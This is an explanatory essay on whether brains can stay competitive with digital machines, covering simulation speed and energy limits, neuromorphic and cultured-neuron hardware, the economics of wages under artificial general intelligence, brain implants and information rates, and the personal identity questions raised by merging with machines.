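The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a vast number of them at once. Bostrom points out that anything a person does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Recognising a friend's face that quickly relies on millions of neurons working at the same time. Each synapse is a separate piece of machinery that is always available. A chip has far fewer working parts than the brain has synapses, so each part must do the work of many synapses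 in turn.

Suppose a single processor ran at 2 billion cycles per second and could work out the effect of one spike at one synapse in each cycle. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses received one spike per second, the processor would need 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to simulate one second of brain activity, even though its parts would be millions of times faster than neurons.

Real chips have thousands of arithmetic units, which shortens the wait. The general relation is

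speed-up = usable operations per second ÷ operations needed for one second of brain activity.

The RTX 5090 graphics card performs about 10^14 operations per second. If it had enough memory, and if Carlsmith's 10^15 is enough to match a brain, the card could do the brain's work at a tenth of the speed. If matching a brain takes the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simple spiking neurons, the card would run at a ten-thousandth of the brain's speed. These figures assume that the card's full capacity is usable, but brain simulations such as CerebroSim leave most of a machine's capacity idle.

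The number of available operations keeps growing, but no longer mainly because the parts get faster. Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, wrote that clock speeds had risen from kilohertz to gigahertz in his lifetime and then levelled off, so further gains came from adding processors. He also reported a prediction by IBM's Dharmendra Modha that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. In 2022, the Digital Brain still ran 65 times slower than real time.

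Adding processors helps only until they spend most of their time waiting for one another. A simulated spike must not arrive later, by the simulated brain's own clock, than the real one would. This sets a ceiling:

speed-up ≤ signal delay in the brain ÷ signal delay in the machine.

A signal takes about a millisecond to travel between two brain regions 10 centimetres apart. In a machine as small as a brain, light in fibre covers the same distance in half a nanosecond, which limits the machine to about two million times the brain's speed. If the processors are 100 metres apart in a computer hall, the signal takes half a microsecond and the limit drops to about 2,000 times. Switches and software add further delays. A very fast mind therefore has to be small, which makes it harder to power and cool.

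Researchers have measured these effects on a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. When the model appeared in 2014, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams then competed to run it faster. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a record of 22.7 times faster than real time, using four Graphcore processors, which keep memory beside each of their many cores.

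With eight processors instead of four, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons already took less time than any other stage of the simulation, so the extra arithmetic capacity saved little time, and spreading the network over more hardware lost more than that. The people who build such models hope to run them a hundred times faster than real time, because learning can take hours or days of brain time. They have reached less than a quarter of that speed with a network that has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

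Hanson is far more optimistic. In *Scales* he notes that real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 switching times, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain. The calculation is sound if there is enough hardware to process all the neurons in parallel and if energy and cooling are cheap enough to run circuits at that speed, but neither condition is met today.

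### What speed is worth

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. This weakens the link between the argument's fourth and fifth steps. If doubling the speed doubles the cost, one fast emulation does no more work per dollar than two slow ones, and an employer who only wants more work done has no reason to pay for speed. The saving from a faster mind is in memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but no more storage.

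Speed is valuable when the steps of a task must be done in order, or when a rival might finish first. Sandberg gives the example of financial markets, where the fastest trader can take most of the profit. Speed is much less valuable when the work depends on slow physical processes. Motors and machinery respond slowly even to a fast controller, and a trial of a new wheat variety takes a growing season however quickly the scientist thinks.

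A machine that only has to match a person's performance may need far fewer operations than one that emulates the brain. Language models produce text in fragments called tokens, about two to a word, and store what they have learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses. A model that uses 120 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second to produce text at the speed of ordinary speech, less than a five-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the whole brain. This makes the speed premise better supported for machines that do the brain's jobs than for machines that copy the brain.

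### Copying, sharing and growing

Digital machines have other advantages over brains that may matter more than speed. The main one is that the same trained model can run on many different chips, so it is not lost when a particular machine breaks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains that this is possible because engineers use a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to make one chip behave exactly like another.

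The alternative, which Hinton calls mortal computation, is to let a machine learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. The hardware can then be imprecise and use very little power. But what the machine learns, like what a brain learns, works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the older one's outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher. Hinton (2023) calls this process "slow and painful" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

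Identical digital copies of a network can learn from one another far more efficiently than people can. Thousands of copies can each study different data, work out how their connection strengths should change, and then all adopt the average of the changes. In an interview clip from CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that people convey about ten bits per second when they speak. At that rate, a person would need more than 3,000 years to say a trillion bits. The comparison exaggerates the machines' lead, because a sentence can teach a listener something that a network would need many examples to learn. But even if only a thousandth of the exchanged bits were useful, a person would have to talk continuously for three years to match one exchange.

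Exact copying also makes backups possible. Hanson's outline of *The Age of Em* estimates that emulated people could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. Experimenters could also change an emulation, for instance by adding neurons to one region, and restore the earlier version if the change caused harm.

Shared learning would be harder for emulated brains than for language models. Bostrom observes that directly transferring memories requires a standard format, which the first emulations would lack. Someone could copy an emulated surgeon a thousand times, but could not extract her skill and install it in an emulated lawyer. It is also unclear whether two copies of the surgeon could combine what each had learned during a year apart.

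Digital systems can also be made larger than brains. The skull and the slowness of nerve signals both limit a brain's size. Bostrom calculates that a biological brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere about 60 centimetres across, for a signal to make a round trip between any two parts in under 10 milliseconds. Under the same limit, an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. But its distant parts could exchange signals no faster than those of the biological brain, so it would give up speed to gain capacity.

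### Energy per word

The brain uses 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, can draw 700. Efficiency also depends on how much work each does, which these figures leave out, though people often cite them to show that brains are more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared the energy that brains and AI processors use to produce a given amount of language.

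People converse at a median rate of about 200 words per minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, so each word takes about 6 joules. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of the energy per token of 12 language models running on Nvidia processors and doubled them to get the energy per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

Other estimates suggest that this depends on the model. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates a model's energy use from its number of parameters, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range that covers models of different sizes. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a figure for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The table converts these figures to joules per word, at two tokens per word.

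| Producer of the text | Estimate from | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 120 billion parameters | *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | 0.75 |
| Models of various sizes | *Photons = Tokens* | 0.7 to 14 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* | 6 |
| Person talking, brain only | Olin-Ammentorp | 6 |
| Person talking, whole body | 100 watts at the same speaking rate | 30 |

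Counting only the brain's energy favours people, because a brain cannot work without a heart and lungs. The last row corrects this by using the whole body's consumption, which Olin-Ammentorp puts at about 100 watts. Including the energy people use while they sleep would raise the figure further. The measured models also need cooling and supporting equipment, but in an efficient data centre these add only about 10%, too little to change the result.

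Training is a bigger omission, and Olin-Ammentorp treats it separately. At 100 watts, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The largest training runs use thousands of megawatt-hours. But one training run serves every copy of a model, while each person has to grow up and go to school separately. If a training run used 1,000 megawatt-hours and the resulting model wrote a trillion words, training would add 3.6 joules to each word. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a study of an older Arabic language model, calculates that generating about 3 billion tokens would take as much energy as training the model did. GPT-3 reportedly produced 4.5 billion words a day while it was still in testing, so a popular model could pass 3 billion tokens within a day.

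The comparison also treats all words as equally valuable. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer, which can increase energy use more than a hundredfold, according to *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models*. But people also think before they write. Someone who spends an hour on a careful 200-word letter uses 360 joules of brain energy per word, 60 times as much as in conversation. A fair test would give people and machines the same job, hold both to the same standard, and divide the energy each uses by the number of acceptable results it produces.

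Finally, language models are this efficient only when they serve many people at once. To produce each token, a processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes a lot of energy. It can use the parameters for dozens of conversations before fetching the next ones, a technique called batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of conversations, k is the fixed energy of fetching the parameters and m is the extra energy for each conversation. If k were 10 joules and m were 0.2, a token would take 10.2 joules for one user but only 0.4 for fifty. A brain is efficient without this sharing, which gives it an advantage in a body that has to act alone, such as a robot's, while a data centre has the advantage in answering written requests from many people.

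### Energy per spike, and chips modelled on the brain

Copying the brain's activity takes far more energy than matching its output. If 100 trillion synapses each handle 0.7 spikes per second on 20 watts, the brain uses about 0.3 trillionths of a joule per synaptic event, meaning the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues' record-breaking simulation used about 13 billionths of a joule per event, some 46,000 times as much, even though its neurons were very simple. At that rate, a network with as many synaptic events as a human brain would need more than 900 kilowatts. It would run in real time only if the hardware could be scaled up without loss, and the result with eight processors makes that doubtful.

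Designers of neuromorphic chips try to close this gap by placing memory next to the circuits that use it and having those circuits work only when a spike arrives. These chips have a mixed record against ordinary ones. By 2019, SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine made of many small low-power processors, could run the square-millimetre cortex model in real time, using about 0.6 millionths of a joule per synaptic event. By 2023, according to Senk and colleagues, an ordinary gaming graphics card could run it nearly four times faster than real time with an eighth of the energy per event. The card benefited from much newer manufacturing, which its makers could afford because, unlike makers of specialised brain-like chips, they sell to a huge market.

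Some neuromorphic chips are also too restrictive. BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip from Heidelberg that runs faster than biological neurons, has 131,072 synapses, so the cortex model would need more than 2,000 chips. It is better suited to small, fast tasks. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026), the chip locates a sound by the tiny difference between its arrival times at two microphones and generates the signals to control a motor, without another computer. Researchers have also adapted a language model to Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip from Intel, but the model has only 370 million parameters, and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) bases its energy figures on estimates from a preliminary version.

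Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* describes a debate in which Bill Dally of Nvidia said that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers, though useful for simulating biology. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that the necessary analogue electronics were very hard to build. Nvidia sells the chips that neuromorphic ones would replace, but Dally's point is reasonable because most programs, including language models, consist of arithmetic, which gives an advantage to chips that do arithmetic directly.

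Analogue chips could save energy by using the physics of the circuit to add and multiply. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains why this saving has been hard to achieve. A network loses accuracy when engineers transfer it from software to an analogue chip, and its stored connection strengths may then drift. Converting signals to digital form between layers can take more energy and space than the analogue computation itself. Backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, also works poorly on analogue circuits because small mismatches between components cause errors in the calculation.

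Engineers could let each chip learn to compensate for its own faults, but this would make it a mortal computer, whose knowledge nobody could copy exactly to another chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) accepts this limitation and suggests that artificial general intelligence may require it. Hinton doubts that the approach is worthwhile at large scale, because backpropagation works much better there than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware. If he is right, it will be difficult to build silicon hardware that combines a brain's low energy use with a digital machine's ability to share what it learns.

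### Living neurons as hardware

Chirimuuta expects engineers who want brain-like performance will eventually have to turn to living cells. A few companies already have. In 2022, Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs in Melbourne and his colleagues reported on DishBrain, a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position in a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The chip stimulated the cells in a regular pattern when the paddle hit the ball and with random noise when it missed. Within minutes, the cultures kept the ball in play longer than at the start.

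If neural tissue can work as a computer component, it may remain competitive even if human workers do not. Neurons need little energy, form dense three-dimensional networks by themselves, and change their connections as they learn. Stem cells multiply, so a laboratory could in principle expand its supply of neurons faster than a manufacturer could build another chip factory. This would be an advantage if demand for computing outran the supply of chips.

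There is little evidence so far for such a market. A few lines of ordinary code can play Pong almost perfectly, and a computer can practise thousands of games in the time the cells take to play a few. The energy comparison also has to include the equipment that keeps the cells warm, sterile and fed. Thick tissue dies in the middle without blood vessels or a substitute for them, which makes it hard to grow a culture into anything like a brain.

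Cultured neurons are also mortal computers in Hinton's sense. Cells that have learned a task will die, probably within months, and their replacements must learn it from scratch. A company could justify that expense only if the cells learned something valuable from so little experience that training each new culture cost less than training a digital model once and copying it.

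## Whether brains, alone or joined to machines, could still compete

Almost all the neural tissue that employers pay for belongs to human workers. The prediction that neural tissue will become uncompetitive can mean that machines will do a task better than people, that employers will stop paying people to do it, or that people will lose their place in society. None of these guarantees the next. Machines have played chess better than the world champion since 1997, but grandmasters still earn a living because the public likes to watch people play. Clerks who did arithmetic by hand lost their jobs to machines because their employers only wanted the answers.

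An employer who only wants the result will replace a worker once machines are cheap, reliable and plentiful enough. What happens to the worker then depends on her other resources, such as savings, a pension, a vote, or another skill someone will pay for.

### Work for people when machines are better at everything

Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or repair two bicycles in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one bicycle. There is one machine and one person, each works for ten hours, and customers need ten bicycles repaired.

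If the machine does the repairs, it spends five hours on them and writes 100 reports in the other five. The person writes ten more, for a total of 110. If the person does the repairs, the machine can write reports for all ten hours, for a total of 200. The customers get their bicycles either way, but the second arrangement produces 90 more reports. The machine is better at repairing bicycles, but it gives up ten reports for each one it repairs, while the person gives up only one. Economists call this her comparative advantage.

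She can also earn a good wage. If a report sells for $5, a repair that would take the machine half an hour would cost its owner $50 in lost reports, so he gains by paying her anything less than that to do it. She gains if he pays her more than the $5 she could earn by writing a report in the same hour.

Her good wage depends on there being only one machine. Suppose anyone can now rent an identical one for $20 an hour. Competition brings the price of a report down to about $1 and the price of a repair to about $10, so she can earn at most $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $2, she can earn at most $1. Her comparative advantage is the same as before, since a repair still costs the machine ten reports, but she may no longer be able to live on it. In general,

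highest hourly wage = hourly cost of the machine × hours the machine needs to do one hour of the person's work.

A dollar an hour would be enough if food and housing had also become 50 times cheaper. So whether she can live on her wage depends on whether the things she needs get cheaper as fast as her labour does.

### Whether wages would fall below subsistence

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that they probably would not fall as fast, because growing food takes land and energy, and machines need those too. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. The argument uses a standard formula for a country's output:

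Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c.

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. A machine that can do any job counts as another worker, so building a great many of them is like a huge increase in the population.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If machines increase the labour supply a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. Under this formula, wages therefore crash only if machine workers multiply much faster than the factories and railways they use, or if technology stops improving.

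Epoch AI expects technology to stop improving eventually, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. It puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Epoch AI guessed these probabilities rather than deriving them from the formula, and it allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

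In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) makes a similar assumption, that enough computing power can do any job, but expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI. In his model, a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. Computing power keeps growing, output grows in proportion to it, and no shortage of land limits that growth. But wages stop growing, so workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

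Restrepo also explains why people and machines would not simply divide the jobs between them, as the bicycle example might suggest. Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. The machines' output would keep growing, but a fixed number of farmers could not keep up. Food would hold back the economy, so machines would have to farm too. Restrepo calls work like farming a bottleneck, and expects machines to do some of each kind of bottleneck work. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be examples.

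People might keep doing some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reports the hopeful possibility that much of today's work is not important enough to automate. But by Restrepo's reasoning, people keep a job only if they cost less than the computing power that would replace them, so these jobs could survive without paying well.

The amount of computing power available is a more immediate limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second. If matching a brain takes 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith estimates, that is enough to match ten million brains, far fewer than the billions of people who work. This is less reassuring for office workers, because a language model needs far less computing power than a brain's 10^15 to produce text.

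The same paper changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical tasks take much more computation than mental ones. Moravec had noticed this difference in robotics. In the early 1990s a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable. If essential physical work is expensive enough to automate, people can keep doing it for a long time and receive a share of a growing economy. They keep that share indefinitely only if the work is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing.

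### Moravec's robots and Hanson's lawyers

Moravec thought that no kind of work would be safe from machines for long. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that soon "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". This resembles the argument's first premise, that nobody has found a function silicon cannot duplicate, but it is a forecast of what engineers will build. In 1998, he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The water had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and he expected it to cover the peaks, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century.

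In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that robots would displace so much human labour that the average working day would have to shrink to almost nothing to keep everyone employed. He also thought carefully about what people would live on. His timetable for the early stages was too optimistic, since the mass-produced, general-purpose robots he expected between 2000 and 2010 did not appear.

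He imagined that almost everyone would work to amuse or look after other people, while robots did the farming and manufacturing. But service workers need customers with money. A hairdresser today can buy food partly because farm and factory workers pay her to cut their hair. Robots would not buy such services, so money would pile up in the robot industries, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. The owners of those industries could still spend their profits on human services, but everyone else would then depend on them, as townspeople once depended on the gentry.

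Moravec expected voters to refuse this arrangement. He discussed a proposal by the engineer James Albus to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Another proposal was to tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Robots would not be able to vote, and their programs would include laws requiring them to obey.

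The weak point is that voters might not be able to keep control. Moravec himself predicted that companies would learn to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and people may be just as easy to manipulate when they vote. He also noted that companies would leave places that taxed them too heavily.

Hanson (1994) reached a similar forecast in *If Uploads Come First* without assuming that anyone would work out how to program intelligence. He imagined a contract lawyer who has already uploaded and is considering whether to copy herself. The copy could start work immediately, with no childhood or law school to pay for. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. As long as a few uploaded lawyers reasoned this way, they would keep making copies until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them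 would accept. Most contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke this wage down into the cost of running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and 100,000 copies share the cost, it adds only $10 to what each must earn over its career. He agreed that minimum-wage laws could force wages up. But those laws would have to apply everywhere the work could move, and uploads can be sent over a cable.

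Hanson thought that total wealth would grow, so ordinary people who owned shares in companies that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He advised his readers to diversify their investments, and politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. A ban would only delay uploading until hardware was cheaper, which would give the first people to upload an even bigger lead. In the economist Bryan Caplan's restatement of Hanson's view for Econlib, wages fall to subsistence for both people and machines, but people go on consuming far more than subsistence.

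This means people could lose their jobs without losing their place in society, but only if they own assets. Consider a household that earns $50,000 from work and $5,000 from investments. If its wages disappear and its investments pay 20 times as much, its income rises to $100,000. A household with no investments loses all its income and then has no money to buy shares. Hanson acknowledged that many people might not diversify, and that governments have often failed to arrange deals that would leave everyone better off.

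The remaining defence of human work is that customers sometimes want a person. Restrepo answers by imagining an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Some people would not, but therapy is a fairly easy case for him because the patient mainly wants to get better. A chess fan who wants to see two people compete will not accept computers instead, however powerful they are. If people spend a steady share of their income on services they want from a person, human wages can grow with the economy and workers' share of income need not fall to zero. Nobody knows how large that share would be, and Moravec's question about who would have the money still applies.

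### Jobs and wages so far

Wages have not collapsed, but this is weaker evidence against Moravec and Hanson than it seems. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which wages first rise and then fall. At first, computers do only the few jobs they are best at, and people become more productive by working with them. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall along with the price of computing. If this model is right, we could not tell from a period of rising wages whether a crash was coming.

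In the United States, workers' share of income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Average pay can still rise when this share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 55%, for example, average pay rises as long as output per worker grows by more than about 9%. The paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as workers' share falls, though it could increase inequality and lower wages in some industries. The estimate assumes a competitive economy, and the figures for workers' share end before language models came into use.

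Studies of language models at work have found small effects overall. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, with official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but the chatbots had barely changed their pay or hours. But Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford, who examined American payroll records that year, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, compared with less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

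Both findings could be right, because a company can hire fewer beginners without cutting anyone's pay. The effect of AI cannot be fully separated in the Stanford records from other reasons to stop hiring, such as higher interest rates. Both studies also cover programs much weaker than those of late 2026. They show that employers are slow to change how they work even when useful tools are available, but they don't show what employers will do when a machine can do a whole job.

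### Implants as a way to keep up

Some people who accept the forecasts of displacement want to improve the brain rather than protect the market for its work. In 2017, as The Conversation reports, Elon Musk suggested that people might avoid becoming irrelevant by merging with machines. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his essay *The Merge* that merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain interfaces.

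Koch called for a "crash program" of research into safe, inexpensive and long-lasting brain implants, according to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* He hoped they would let people acquire facts and skills without trying, and even join two brains into one mind. Horgan, who wrote the article, replied that nobody knows how the brain encodes information. Koch had once told him that the code for hearing differs from the code for smell, and that there may be no universal principle behind them.

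Existing implants are experimental devices for people with paralysis or similar conditions. Musk's company Neuralink makes one with 1,024 electrodes, on threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. By January 2026 the company had enrolled 21 people in its trials. By then its competitor Synchron had implanted a 16-electrode device in ten people. Surgeons insert this device through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull.

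The best results for communication come from people who can no longer speak clearly. In 2023 a Stanford team used 128 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The system produced 62 words per minute from a large vocabulary, with about a quarter of them wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes with another patient and got up to 97.5% of the words right, at about half the speed. These are large improvements for someone who could barely communicate, but people without an implant converse at about 200 words per minute.

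More electrodes would probably help, up to a point. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the number of signals an implant can record, the amount of information a computer can extract from them, and the rate at which a person can decide what to say. Better hardware directly increases the number of signals and, to some extent, the information extracted, but it may do little to speed up the person's decisions. A decoder with deep enough access to the brain will pick up words that the user is reading, imagining or deliberately not saying, as well as words she wants to send. She still has to choose among them, which takes time. Predicting her words can save some of this effort, as it does on a phone.

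Jiang also doubts that skills could be downloaded. A pianist's skill depends on the shape and strength of her hands, her hearing, and the way she corrects mistakes as she plays. Copying a pattern of activity from her cortex into someone else's would help only if it suited the other person's hands and senses. Stimulation might speed up practice but probably could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

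### The brain as the slow part

Even a perfect implant might not keep people competitive. In The Conversation, the roboticist Michael Milford granted that a person could at first help a machine with tasks it does badly, such as making decisions that depend on context. For example, altering an image by less than 1% may make a program mistake a person for a bicycle, but a human guard might not be fooled. Machines improve much faster than brains do, however, so he expected less and less reason to include the brain.

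A rule from computer design shows how much a slow part can matter. Suppose a fraction f of a task has to pass through the brain, and a machine does the rest s times as fast as a person could. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction of the original work that a person must still do. If a report used to take a person an hour and checking it still takes three minutes, f is 5%. A machine that is 100 times as fast makes the whole job about 17 times as fast. One that is a million times as fast makes it just under 20 times as fast, because the three minutes remain. Working on several reports at once doesn't raise this limit, since the person can check only 20 an hour.

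She could check less. If she spends 3.6 seconds on each report, f falls to 0.1% and the limit rises to 1,000, but she can do little more than glance at the title. A competitor who doesn't check at all has no such limit, and will win if customers care only about speed and the machine makes few mistakes. The person who checks for three minutes keeps her job if she catches errors that would cost more than the delay.

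The limit also matters less to someone whose job is to give permission. A judge, a shareholder or a voter may take weeks over a decision, and the machines have to wait if the law requires it. An implant would add little here, because such a person's protection comes from the law. If countries or companies that did without this approval gained a large advantage, there would be pressure to change the law.

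### Ten bits per second

How slow the brain is depends on how one measures it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on information at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys per second, and English is so predictable that each letter conveys only about one bit. The estimates for memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube are similar.

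*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that one eye has six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and that each can signal about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. High-definition video, by comparison, takes 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024). The brain discards nearly all of the cones' information before the person acts.

If the limit lies in the brain rather than in the fingers or the mouth, an implant will not remove it. Caltech, where Zheng and Meister work, predicted in its announcement of their paper that people would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second. The results so far are consistent with this. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, while its own engineers managed about 10.

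The figure of 10 bits per second is open to dispute. In 2019 the linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages. They measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. A listener who also uses the topic and the rest of the sentence can predict more, so each syllable gives her less new information, which may explain part of the difference. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the limit at less than 50 bits per second across many tasks. He runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has no commercial reason to make the limit look low.

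A more serious criticism is that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube counts as a choice worth a few bits, but the measure ignores a great deal of precise work by the fingers, muscles and sense of touch. Jiang adds that all the estimates come from people acting through their bodies. People might have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never gets out, but nobody has measured this. If people with good implants learned after long practice to communicate much faster than anyone can talk, the limit would be in the body after all.

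A few bits can also have large effects. When two people know each other and the subject well, one word may settle a complicated plan. A machine that knew its user equally well could do a lot with 10 bits per second. But this is a weak argument for an implant, because the user could say the same word aloud. Unless there is a faster stream inside the brain, a healthy person's speech is already close to the highest rate that Angle allows, so an implant could save only a little time.

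### Removing the limit by removing the tissue

Replacing the slow part would raise the limit, and Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery was meant to do this. Suppose each part of the brain contributes equally to the time a thought takes, and the replacements are so fast that their own time is negligible. With 90% of the tissue replaced, the patient can think at most ten times as fast as before. To think a thousand times as fast, as Moravec hoped, she would have to replace 99.9%.

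Each step that makes her more competitive therefore leaves her with less living tissue, and the last remnants hold her back the most. This kind of merging is a way to try to save the person while accepting that neural tissue will become uncompetitive, and she may lose something else in the process.

It would not protect her wages either. Once she runs entirely on a computer, she is in the position of Hanson's contract lawyer. Anyone with similar skills who is willing to be copied can compete with her, and her pay will fall towards the cost of the hardware she runs on. To live well, she would need property or legal protection, just as she would if she had kept her brain.

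## What people could lose by merging

A person who merges with a machine could lose her life, her consciousness or other things she values, and keeping one does not guarantee keeping the others. She might cease to exist, even if someone with her memories wakes up afterwards. Whoever wakes up might feel nothing. Or she might survive with her feelings intact but lose her body, her privacy or control over her own mind. The risks depend on how she merges. An implant leaves nearly all of her brain in place, neural replacement removes it piece by piece, and uploading, as most writers imagine it, destroys it.

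### Whether she would still exist

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) used billiard balls to distinguish two meanings of "the same". Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If he paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Philosophers call being the same thing in this second sense numerical identity. Similarly, an accident can change someone's character so much that her friends call her a different person, though she has not died. A woman who fears that merging would kill her fears that nobody alive afterwards will be numerically identical to her, however closely they resemble her.

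On a bodily view, a person exists as long as her living body does, or at least enough of her brain. On a psychological view, she exists as long as someone inherits her memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have favoured some version of the psychological view.

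Parfit denied that survival is a further fact beyond these continuities. If someone knows that several trees grow together on a hill and then hears that they form a copse, she learns only about the word "copse". Similarly, he argued in *The Unimportance of Identity*, if we knew exactly how much of a patient's body and mind had continued, we would know everything that had happened to her, and whether to call the survivor by her name would be a question about language.

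His best-known case is a machine for travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in the traveller's body and then destroys the body, and another machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and thinks the trip went well. Later, engineers introduce a scanner that doesn't destroy the body. The traveller steps out on Earth, learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, and talks to his replica by video. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. They seem to be two people, since neither feels it when the other pinches himself. But the replica is just as he would have been if the scanner had destroyed the original.

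A psychological view has to explain why the replica is the traveller in one case but not in the other. Some of its defenders add that a person survives only if exactly one successor inherits her mind. This condition gives plausible answers, but it also means that her survival could depend on whether a technician in another building had started a second copy.

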